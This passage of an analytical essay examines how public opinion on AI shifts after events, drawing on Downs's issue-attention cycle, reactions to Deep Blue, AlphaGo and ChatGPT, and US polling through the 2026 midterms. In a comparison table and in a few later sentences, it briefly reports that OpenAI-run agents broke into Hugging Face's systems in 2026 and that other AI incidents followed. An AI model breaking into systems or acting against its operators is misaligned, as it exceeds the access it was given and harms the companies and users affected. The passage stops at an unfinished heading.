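An event that does alarm people may not hold their attention. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage cycle of interest in domestic problems. An invented case illustrates the stages here, in which insurers use AI that wrongly denies claims for medical treatment.

1. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices. Patients complain one at a time. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than when the public finally took an interest.
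2. Then comes alarmed discovery, together with "euphoric enthusiasm" about solving the problem. A child dies after a refusal, the story leads the news, and politicians promise a quick fix.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. Human reviewers would raise everyone's premiums, and insurers profit from the present system.
4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others are bored. Meanwhile another issue has usually reached the second stage and is competing for attention.
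5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Any agency or law that the enthusiasm produced usually survives, and Downs thought the issue would still get more attention on average than before its discovery.

Simonpoli (2023) applies the cycle to George Floyd's murder and to the photograph of a drowned child washed ashore. Both caused an outcry, but coverage faded while racism continued and people kept dying in the Mediterranean.

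Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These generally hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or are no longer. AI that replaces illustrators fits the first two conditions, since few people are illustrators and many like cheap pictures. If AI took jobs from most households, the first condition would fail and attention might last, as it often does for the economy. AI may not fit the third condition, because companies keep releasing new models. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites earlier research finding that coverage of AI jumps around major breakthroughs and policy debates. Repeated bursts of news could restart the cycle before interest had faded completely.

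Downs based his stages on his impression of environmental politics and did not measure attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by tracking changes to US federal government organisations. They found that these changes rose and fell in cycles, peaking during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review other studies that tested Downs's claims. Critics have objected that Downs had too many stages and overlooked how new institutions can keep an issue alive.

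Polling on the environment suggests that Downs's cycle describes an issue's salience much better than people's attitudes to it. *Environment an enduring concern*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, reviewed a decade of polling and found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers about the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted. A later article in the magazine, *Public opinion on the environment*, reported large majorities in favour of it across all classes and social groups.

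Concern can also build slowly through this cycle. Suppose 1% of people name AI as the top problem, an accident raises this to 8%, and a year later it is 2%. Another accident raises it to 10%, and a year after that it is 3%. Someone who looked only at the month after each accident would greatly overestimate the lasting change, which is one point a year.

### Were past events too small to count?

People who expect a single event to change public opinion can reply that chess programs, a rude chatbot and some laboratory tests harmed nobody, so the public's indifference to them does not show how it would react to a thousand deaths or a bank run caused by AI. This reply is reasonable, because in the threshold model a shock can have almost no effect while a slightly larger one gets everybody talking.

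Gwern complains that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people who demand one are in effect saying that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. If they specified the size of event beforehand, the results could count for or against their view. Suppose a believer says that any AI accident killing at least ten people has a 50% chance of shifting opinion by ten points, and a sceptic says 5%. Three such accidents happen, and opinion does not shift. The believer gave this result a probability of $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, and the sceptic gave it $0.95^3$, or about 86%. An onlooker who had thought each equally likely to be right should now give the believer about a 13% chance. But if the believer then says that the accident must kill a hundred people, the three accidents no longer count as evidence.

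Supporters of the other two views can make similar excuses. If an event changes nothing, Elmore's supporters can say that the public was not prepared. People who believe in accumulation can say that an event that changes a lot only brought out concern that had been building for years. Pollsters can at least measure preparation beforehand. They could ask people in January whether they think AI might escape human control, and interview the same people again after an accident.

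### What the polls should show on each view

If an event's effect depends on preparation, the same event should affect prepared people much more than others. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 already understand the danger, and an accident raises the share of them who name AI as the top problem from 2% to 25%. Among the other 800, the share stays at 1%. The overall share rises from about 1% to about 6%. If campaigners had prepared 600 people instead of 200, the same accident would have raised it to about 15%.

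The accident may mainly change how much priority people give AI, because those who already understood the danger were probably worried before it. Elmore thinks most people already distrust the AI industry and would support a pause, but rank other issues higher. If the preparation view is right, polls taken just after an event should also find disagreement about its cause, particularly among unprepared people. A large and lasting rise in concern among people who had never thought about AI's dangers would count against the view. A rise only among prepared people would support it without proving it, since they probably also follow the news more closely.

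If the accumulation view is right, attitudes should drift steadily, with no step at the date of any event. The drift should be fastest among people whose work, schools or bills AI has affected. Salience may jump after an accident but should fall back within months, perhaps to slightly above its earlier level. A lasting ten-point jump in attitudes within two months would be strong evidence against this view, because a drift of half a point a month explains only one of those ten points. It would also be evidence against the view if AI took many jobs over several years and the people who lost them felt the same about AI as everyone else.

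## Which demonstrations of AI capability could move opinion

Three demonstrations are evidence of how people have reacted to new AI abilities. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, the program AlphaGo beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Concern about AI rose sharply in the United States after ChatGPT's release, though not immediately. None of the three was a disaster, so they are weaker evidence of how people would react to an accident.

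### Deep Blue and thirty years of newspaper coverage

Nobody was tracking opinion on AI with repeated polls in 1997, so the best record of the reaction to Deep Blue is newspaper coverage. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found more than 8,000 and paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and to mark which hopes or fears from a fixed list it expressed.

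Deep Blue affected what articles about AI discussed. In the late 1990s, "chess" was one of the keywords most closely associated with these articles, along with "Mars" and "Hubble telescope". But the study reports no surge in coverage after the match. The share of articles mentioning AI was lowest in 1995 and began to rise steeply only in late 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue won. Fast and Horvitz are unsure what caused the rise, but they note that it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting where scientists discussed AI's long-term future.

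The coverage included two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one. Fears changed gradually. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and worry about jobs grew sharply in the last few years. Hopes for health care also grew, and a demonstration contributed to some of them. After IBM's Watson beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the paper reported on plans to use it to diagnose patients.

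The trend in fear of losing control is based on little data, because the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it flagged were mistakes. Requiring two workers to agree removed the mistakes but missed 41% of the real cases. Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed the same upward trend, so it probably was not just a change in one newspaper's coverage. However, neither reporters nor Reddit users are a representative sample of the public.

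### AlphaGo in Britain and South Korea

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. That January, when the program had beaten only the European champion, the British pollster YouGov (2016) asked 4,389 adults whether computers would become as intelligent as humans within 100 years. Just after Lee's defeat, YouGov (2016) asked 5,018 adults whether AI's possibilities made them more excited or afraid. Opinion was divided both times, with no answer getting more than 37%, but the questions differed, so the polls can't show whether anyone's view had changed.

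*AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) cites a British Science Association survey in which 60% of respondents feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The survey came out in the same week as AlphaGo's victory, so the interviews probably took place earlier, which suggests that many Britons were already worried about AI before AlphaGo won.

South Korea is a better test, because Go is popular there and the loser was a national celebrity. *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) says the match was the first time the whole of Korean society had witnessed the power of AI. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a public shock, and says the government responded with a strategy to strengthen the country's AI industry. This suggests that officials did not take the shock to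 mean the public wanted less AI.

AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia’s “Sputnik Moment”?* used Google search data to find that searches about AI spiked during AlphaGo's match in countries where many people had searched for "AlphaGo" and hardly moved in countries where few had. Some of the spike was presumably people looking up the match itself, and search data doesn't show whether people were pleased or alarmed. Google reported that sales of Go boards surged in Korea, so some viewers came away more interested in Go than in AI.

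The evidence on Korean attitudes is mixed. Researchers interviewed 22 people about the match for *Us vs. Them* (2017) and found that they spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", comparable to a human, and feared it as a possible threat to their existence. *Multi-Category Sentiment Analysis for Social Opinion Related to Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2018) sorted comments on Korean online news about AI from 2016 and 2017 into seven categories, including fear, anger and happiness. Happiness was the most common category for most of the events studied, and anger declined over the two years. Neither study used a representative sample, and people who comment on technology news may like technology more than most people do.

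The largest measured change in Korea seems to have come after news coverage of the match had faded. SGGP's *S. Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs*, a Vietnamese newspaper's version of a Korean wire story, describes an April poll of 1,041 people by the Korea Press Foundation. In it, 89.9% expected the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that covers AI and other new technology, to shrink the job market, up 24.3 points from the same survey a year before. Maeng says the phrase was launched at the World Economic Forum just before the match, so the first of the two surveys can't have been earlier than April 2016, when Lee had already lost. The rise therefore happened at least partly in the following year, or later.

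AlphaGo may have started a discussion that frightened people about jobs over the next year, or it may have had little to do with that fear, since politicians and journalists were by then talking constantly about the fourth industrial revolution. Either way, a poll taken three weeks after the match would have missed most of the change. The poll that asked about job losses also found that 82.6% thought the fourth industrial revolution would benefit mankind, so most people who expected it to destroy jobs must also have thought it would do good.

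### ChatGPT and the rise in concern in 2023

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. In mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the figure was 38%. It rose to 52% in early August 2023 and was 51% in August 2024.

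Pew interviewed more than 5,000 people each time, so the 14-point rise in the share who were more concerned than excited is far too large to be chance. About two-thirds of the rise came from the group that was equally concerned and excited, which fell from 46% to 36%. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%.

This is the closest thing to a turning point in American opinion on AI up to 2024. The change was large and lasted at least a year, but its speed is unknown because Pew did not ask the question between December and August. Concern could have jumped in a single month or risen by nearly two points every month. During that gap, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May leading researchers and executives signed a statement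 comparing the danger of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

This episode fits all three views of how opinion changes. People who believe in single events can say ChatGPT started it. Elmore's supporters can say that concern rose only once experts had told people how to interpret what they were seeing, and believers in slow accumulation can point to millions of ordinary encounters with the chatbot. But the flat reading in December counts against the simplest single-event view, in which people see something astonishing and change their minds at once.

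But most people may not have noticed ChatGPT when Pew began its December interviews, twelve days after the launch. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between the launch and 1 February 2023. Only about 20% of those users had joined the discussion by the time Pew's interviews began. The general public was presumably slower than Twitter users to notice ChatGPT.

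Rauchfleisch and colleagues call ChatGPT's launch a focusing event. This stretches Birkland's definition, which requires harm or a sign that harm is possible. They used a language model to classify tweets about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and to infer users' occupations and countries from their profiles. They checked its tone classifications by hand and found that 87% were correct. About half the tweets were neutral, 31% were positive and 18% were negative.

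People whose occupations required more programming skill tended to join the discussion earlier. Those whose occupations required more writing skill joined later and were less positive. For each extra unit of writing skill, the odds of a tweet being positive rather than neutral were about 10% lower. On 10 December, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, which drew a wave of criticism from writers, editors and art directors. Though a minor event, it made immediately clear to them what AI might do to their livelihoods.

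The discussion became more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to sceptics joining rather than early users changing their minds. Suppose 100 programmers are tweeting about AI and 60 are positive. If 100 writers then join and only 20 are positive, the positive share drops from 60% to 40% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Their evidence for this is suggestive, because people who joined later were less positive on average. But someone who first tweeted in January was observed only from January on, so if everyone had become more sceptical by then, newcomers would have looked more sceptical too. Comparing the same users' tweets in December and January would be a stronger test. Newcomers can't explain Pew's result, because Pew samples the whole adult population each time. Many Americans must have answered differently in August 2023 than they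 would have in December.

### Comparing possible future events

Unlike the chess and Go programs, ChatGPT was open to anyone, and many people could imagine it doing part of their job. A smaller case shows why this may matter. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes a Twitter user who in 2020 posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's software for cropping pictures cut out Obama both times. People thousands of miles away could run the same test with their own pictures, and some tried it with characters from *The Simpsons*.

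Twitter soon abandoned the software. Shaffer Shane thinks the test spread because anyone could repeat it, a screenshot made sense on its own, and its results pointed directly to the algorithm as the cause. He shows that the test changed a company's behaviour but offers no evidence about the wider public. The case suggests useful questions to ask about any event that might change opinion. The answers in this table are judgements.

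| Event | Can a layperson see it? | Is anyone harmed? | Is AI clearly the cause? | Does it touch the viewer's own life? | Nearest case so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoffs traced to AI | Yes | Yes | Often disputed | Yes, for many workers | Employers citing AI when they cut jobs |
| Cyberattack that stops a service | Yes | Yes | Rarely at first | Yes, for its users | Colonial Pipeline in 2021, without AI |
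| AI acting against its operators | Mostly through experts | Not always | Yes, if records survive | Seldom | OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 |
| Lethal accident | Yes | Yes | Yes for a car, less so in a hospital | Yes, if they use the same roads or hospitals | Self-driving car death in Arizona in 2018 |
| Fraud or deepfake that decides something important | Only after exposure | Yes | Usually, after exposure | Sometimes | A $25 million video-call fraud in Hong Kong in 2024 |
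| Medical cure | Yes | No | Partly, with scientists sharing the credit | Yes, for patients and families | AI predictions of protein structures |
| Mathematical or scientific breakthrough | No | No | Often disputed | No | The mathematics results of 2026 |

Mass layoffs have the best chance of changing opinion permanently, because people who lose their jobs are reminded of it every day and their neighbours worry about being next. The Korean poll and the writers' tweets both suggest that people feel AI threatens their work. But layoffs seldom have one date or one undisputed cause. One executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, to impress investors, while another may not mention AI, to avoid a row. Concern would probably rise gradually unless a very large employer dismissed tens of thousands of people on one day and said AI was replacing them.

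A lethal accident is more likely to change opinion suddenly, and there is already some evidence of this. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA found that the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, and was 71% in early 2019.

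The rise in fear after Uber's crash may only have undone a recent improvement, since AAA's figure in early 2017 was 78%. Uber's crash may also not be the only cause, because a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died that same March. AAA asked about riding in a self-driving car, and people can be afraid of that without becoming more worried about chatbots. Similarly, the public did not turn against computers when a robot arm killed a factory worker, a death that Fast and Horvitz found in *New York Times* abstracts from the early 1980s.

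Each of the other harmful events has a bigger weakness. Users would notice a cyberattack at once, but might blame someone else long before investigators traced it to an AI. When an AI acts against its operators, as in the incidents of summer 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, the evidence is in records that few people can read. An AI developer could make the danger easier to see by publishing a version of the test that anyone could run, as Twitter's users could test the cropping software. But people might find the result funny, as they did Sydney's threats.

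A successful deepfake can't change public opinion on AI until it is exposed, because people don't know it is fake. In a Hong Kong fraud, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred money after a video call with what appeared to be colleagues. The story alarmed people because the firm discovered the deception. If a faked recording decided a close election and was then exposed, people would dispute whether it had changed the result, and the winner's supporters would have a strong motive to say it hadn't. That could divide opinion on AI by party without making the country as a whole more worried.

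### Events that could improve opinion

A cure for a common disease is the most obvious good news AI could bring. Most families include someone who might need one, and even people who had never used a chatbot would understand the benefit.

However, medical progress is usually slow, and the credit for it is shared. Suppose an AI designs a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The company announces the molecule one year, publishes the results of a small trial two years later, and wins approval several years after that. Patients then get the drug from a doctor who may never mention AI. The protein predictions in the table are an example. The scientists behind DeepMind's program AlphaFold shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for them. Two months before the prize, in Pew's August survey, 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Few Americans would have had reason to connect a protein's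 shape with their own health.

A cure might also make people more hopeful about AI in medicine without making them less worried about their jobs. In the Korean poll, large majorities expressed hope and fear at once. Someone who became more hopeful in this way might move from "more concerned" to "equally concerned and excited" on Pew's question, which would count as an improvement even if she was as worried as before.

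Opinion can also improve without a striking event. AAA's figure fell from 78% to 63% during 2017 with no obvious trigger, a larger change than the rise after the Arizona crash. People may have heard more about self-driving cars and grown used to the idea. If useful products reassure people in this way, the change will not be traceable to a particular day.

### Mathematics and persuasion in 2026

In 2026 AI reached two milestones that would once have seemed likely to startle people. One was in research mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of difficult problems, in July 2025, the best AI score on that tier was about 5%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. Epoch had corrected the set in between, so the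 two scores are not exactly comparable, but corrections alone could not plausibly explain a gap of more than 90 points.

The other milestone was in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The share of Americans who named technology in response to Gallup's most-important-problem question never rose above 1% between October 2025 and September 2026. That period covers most of the progress on FrontierMath and the three months after the persuasion paper came out in June. Attitudes toward AI could still have changed, since the question does not measure them.

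The four questions in the table help explain why neither milestone stood out. A layperson can't check a proof in research mathematics, and nobody is hurt by one. Persuasion is closer to ordinary life, but someone whom a chatbot has talked into a donation experiences only a pleasant conversation and doesn't see that it would have worked on her neighbours too. A scandal could make that visible, for example if investigators published the conversations in which a campaign's AI had changed thousands of votes.

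It is too early to judge the public reaction to the latest mathematics produced by AI, because the September polls ended before it was published. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that the results it had not checked formally could contain errors.

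## American opinion in 2025 and 2026: gradual drift or reaction to events

Americans' hostility to AI rose by 8 to 11 points, depending on the poll, in roughly the year before AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The public learned of the break-in in July 2026. Other laboratories then reported incidents of their own, and in September several leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Polls taken since the break-in show no clear change in the trend. This pattern fits a gradual shift driven by people's everyday contact with AI better than a reaction to a single event, which should have produced a sudden jump in the polls.

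### The rise in hostility before July

Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone in mid-March 2026. Birnbaum reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points, to 70%. The poll's margin of error was 3.3 points. If the 2025 poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between the two is about 4.7 points, so neither rise is likely to be due to chance.

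Gallup found a similar rise in its annual survey with Bentley University. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good is 39%, up from 31% in 2025. Semafor had reported this result by 29 July. Interviews and analysis take time, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before news of the break-in.

The Gallup and Quinnipiac polls use almost the same words, but their latest figures are 16 points apart. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives. Someone who treated the two polls as one series would conclude that hostility fell between March and July, although each pollster found that it had risen.

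The rise also started from a low point. Gallup's figure was 40% in 2023, so the change in 2026 only undid two years of improvement. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly moved after jumping in 2023, and was 50% in results published in September 2025. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects surveys up to May 2026 and concludes that every available measure points the same way. That is roughly right for the year before the summer, but too strong for the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

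Young adults' opinions changed most. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year; it had been 27% in 2024. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

Alberto cites a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, published in April 2026 by Gallup and two partners. Excitement about AI fell by 14 points in a year to 22%, while anger rose by 9 points to 31%. Among those who used AI every day, excitement fell by 18 points. At least for young people, this counts against the idea that people who use AI without mishap come to worry less about it. However, the daily users may have started out more excited, so their excitement had more room to fall.

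Americans came to like AI less without becoming much more impressed by its abilities. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. Despite three years of rapid progress, the share answering "worse" fell by only 7 points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice, and most of those who changed moved to "about as well". The share who think AI does more harm than good rose by more than 7 points in the single year to 2026.

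### Opposition to data centres

Opinion moved furthest on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Alberto reports that in polls of registered voters by Change Research, support for building data centres locally fell from 51% in March 2025 to about 25% by April 2026, while opposition rose from 26% to 65%. In Virginia, which has more experience of data centres than most states, the share of voters comfortable with having one nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. In May, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, making a local data centre less popular than a local nuclear power station.

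Rising electricity bills are an obvious everyday cause of these changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), an Associated Press story from that November, describes electricity costs as a key issue in the month's elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia. Georgia Power had raised its bills six times in two years, and two Republicans on the state's utility commission lost their seats to Democrats. Analysts blamed the higher bills partly on demand from data centres, and also on grid repairs and protection against extreme weather. The elections took place eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

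However, personal experience can't account for the whole shift. In Marquette Law School polls of Wisconsin voters, the share who said the costs of large data centres outweigh their benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026. It rose from 56% to 85% among Democrats and from 55% to 76% among independents, but only from 53% to 55% among Republicans. These groups are smaller than the full sample of 818, so their figures are less certain, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain such a large difference between the parties' changes. Republicans and Democrats in Wisconsin buy electricity from the same companies, so if higher bills had changed people's minds directly, opinion should have shifted in both parties.

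A more likely explanation is that the issue became partisan over the winter, and that many Democrats and independents took their view from politicians, campaigners or the news. Something similar may have happened in Loudoun County, Virginia. Data centres pay for schools and keep property taxes down there, but in the Virginia poll, 51% of the county's residents thought data centres were making their tax bills worse.

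The Wisconsin change is also faster than the accumulation view implies. Opinion there moved fifteen points in four months, or nearly four points a month, and no disaster or national turning point explains it. In Quinnipiac's polls, opinion on AI in general moved about a quarter as fast. People may change their minds quickly about a building proposed for a particular field because many have never thought about it before and then hear one side's arguments repeatedly.

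### What changed after the break-in

Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, so this question is the best place to look for a sudden change in how important they consider AI. The table shows the share who named technology in the first seven months of 2026, alongside three other answers. Gallup may have counted some answers about AI under unemployment instead, but only 1% to 3% of Americans named unemployment in any of these months.

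| 2026 | Computers and technology | War in the Middle East | Fuel prices | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 10% |
| February | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 20% |
| March | under 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| April | 1% | 8% | 3% | 11% |
| May | under 0.5% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| June | under 0.5% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| July | under 0.5% | 3% | 2% | 12% |

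April's 1% was not new, since Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) shows the same figure for December 2025. Gallup interviewed people for the July poll from the 1st to the 19th, so it mainly measures opinion before the news. Technology was still no higher than 1% in August and September.

The other columns show how answers change when an event does reach people. Hardly anyone named war in the Middle East in February. After the United States went to war with Iran, 8% named it in April, but only 3% did in July, even though fuel was still expensive. The share naming immigration doubled in one month, then fell by more than half by May. If the break-in had affected Americans as the war did, Gallup's August or September poll would have shown it. The polls could have missed a much weaker reaction, because with roughly a thousand respondents, a true rise from 0.4% to 1% means only about six more people.

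Gallup usually interviews in the first half of the month, so its September poll can have captured little of the reaction to the calls for a slowdown. By November, 20% of respondents named inflation, matching the highest reading in more than forty years, according to Scripps News' *Democrats get post-election boost as Americans remain negative on economy*. Another 16% named the economy in general, and the share naming fuel fell to 3%, from 7% in October. The article gives no figure for technology, which was evidently far from the top of the list but could have risen by a point or two.

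Reuters/Ipsos polls provide the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of attitudes. The share choosing "negative impact" in a question about AI rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If about 1,000 people answered each time, the margin of error for the change is 4.2 points before accounting for weighting, so this increase alone could be chance.

Even if the three-point rise is real, that month's news may explain little of it. Before the summer, Quinnipiac's figure had been climbing by about a point a month, and a similar trend would account for one of the three points. The August reading of 36% can serve as a baseline for the calls for a slowdown, but it came after the break-in was public knowledge, so it would already include any shock from the break-in.

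One Pew series does span the summer, though it is about the economy. Pew asked people how concerned they were about various economic problems in consecutive rounds that ended on 12 July and 4 October. The share who were very concerned about people being unable to find work rose from 44% to 48% between the two rounds, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Pew interviewed 5,062 adults in the autumn. If July's sample was about as big, the margin of error for the change is between 2 and 3 points, so the rise is probably real.

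If news about AI had made Americans fear for their jobs, some of that fear should have shown up in the answers to this question. But concern about food prices rose by 7 points over the same weeks and concern about petrol and energy by 14, which suggests that people were gloomier about the economy in general. Concern about finding work had also been rising for years, from 29% in October 2022 to 40% in September 2024 and 45% in January 2026, and the autumn figure is close to that trend.

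By contrast, the share of people very concerned about energy prices rose 31 points in nine months. On one pollster's question, it was 43% in January, before the war with Iran, 60% in July and 74% in October. Everyone could see the cause at the petrol station. Nobody has published a change of that size in attitudes to AI over any nine months, before or after the break-in.

Some yearly surveys found that concern had grown, but they don't show when during the year it grew. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the year (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*,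 2026). Both results would be the same if the whole increase had happened by June.

### The autumn polls

In October, after the calls for a slowdown, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a poll that Politico and Public First published in May, 44% thought AI was developing too quickly. If the two polls were comparable, that would be a rise of 20 points in five months, a period that included the break-in and the slowdown calls, and it would support the view that single events can shift opinion sharply.

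The gap between 44% and 64% is not reliable evidence that opinion shifted, because differences in wording and sample could easily account for all 20 points. The same May poll found that 43% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while NBC News had found 57% among registered voters in March. Comparing those figures in the same way would suggest that Americans warmed to AI by 14 points in the spring, but Quinnipiac, Gallup and Change Research all found that Americans had become more negative about AI over the year.

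The other autumn results also show levels of opinion rather than changes. Half of the adults in Pew's October survey were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly more than were very concerned about people finding work. CNBC found that 63% of voters did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% would support one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Quinnipiac had found 65% against in March. The two polls worded their questions differently, so the two-point drop is not meaningful, but nothing in these results suggests that the summer's incidents made people much more hostile to data centres.

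CNBC's poll also shows that people can support AI development without wanting a data centre nearby. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. But only 29% of the same group would support a data centre within ten miles of home, and 40% would oppose it. Opposition to a local data centre is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear AI.

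### AI in the November midterms

A month before the congressional elections, Pew asked registered voters how important each of sixteen issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, just behind abortion and gun policy, with 44% calling it "very important." The economy ranked first, with 84%. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) also reports that 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans.

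Other pollsters found much the same. In an AP-NORC poll, about four voters in ten wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. About as many said the same of investigating the Trump administration, and twice as many said it of lowering the cost of living. Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that the share of Americans naming inflation as their most important issue reached a new high in October.

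These figures are consistent with Gallup's finding that almost no one names technology unprompted, since nearly half of voters agree that AI matters a lot only after a pollster has mentioned it. A candidate who raised the subject could therefore expect a sympathetic hearing, though few voters would have brought it up themselves.

Voters in some places decided directly on data centres. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. It took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre in February. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning.

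The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Harwood's was one of nine measures that did not use the words "data center". The restricting side averaged 64% in those nine, against 76% in the 38 that used the words. Lundry takes this to mean that the wording mattered. It may have, but different towns voted on the two kinds of measure, so differences between the towns could also explain the gap. The places that held votes were also not typical. Residents of Wilmington had to collect signatures to get the rezonings on the ballot, and a town where nobody objected would not have held a vote.

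National surveys of voters suggest that opposition to data centres was widespread. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in its exit polls said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having one built in their community, as did most Republicans. Most voters also thought AI did more harm than good, and these were the voters who opposed a local data centre.

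It is harder to say whether this helped the Democrats win Congress. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, argues that it probably did. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of those who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't show whether people opposed data centres before they decided to vote Democratic. Several Democrats, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio, made data centres central to their campaigns, and people who already planned to vote for them may have adopted their view.

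Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see. The priorities in every poll support the first claim. The August survey gives less support to the second. When researchers asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, only 10% mentioned utility costs. The most common reason was the environment, which 28% mentioned, while 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

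That last figure bears more directly on the summer's events than any other in the survey. The researchers asked their open-ended question about AI data centers only weeks after Americans heard that AI agents had attacked a company, so people frightened by the news could have mentioned it. Some said AI should be proven safe before anyone deploys it on a large scale, but more than twice as many talked about water and other environmental harm.

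### Which view fits best

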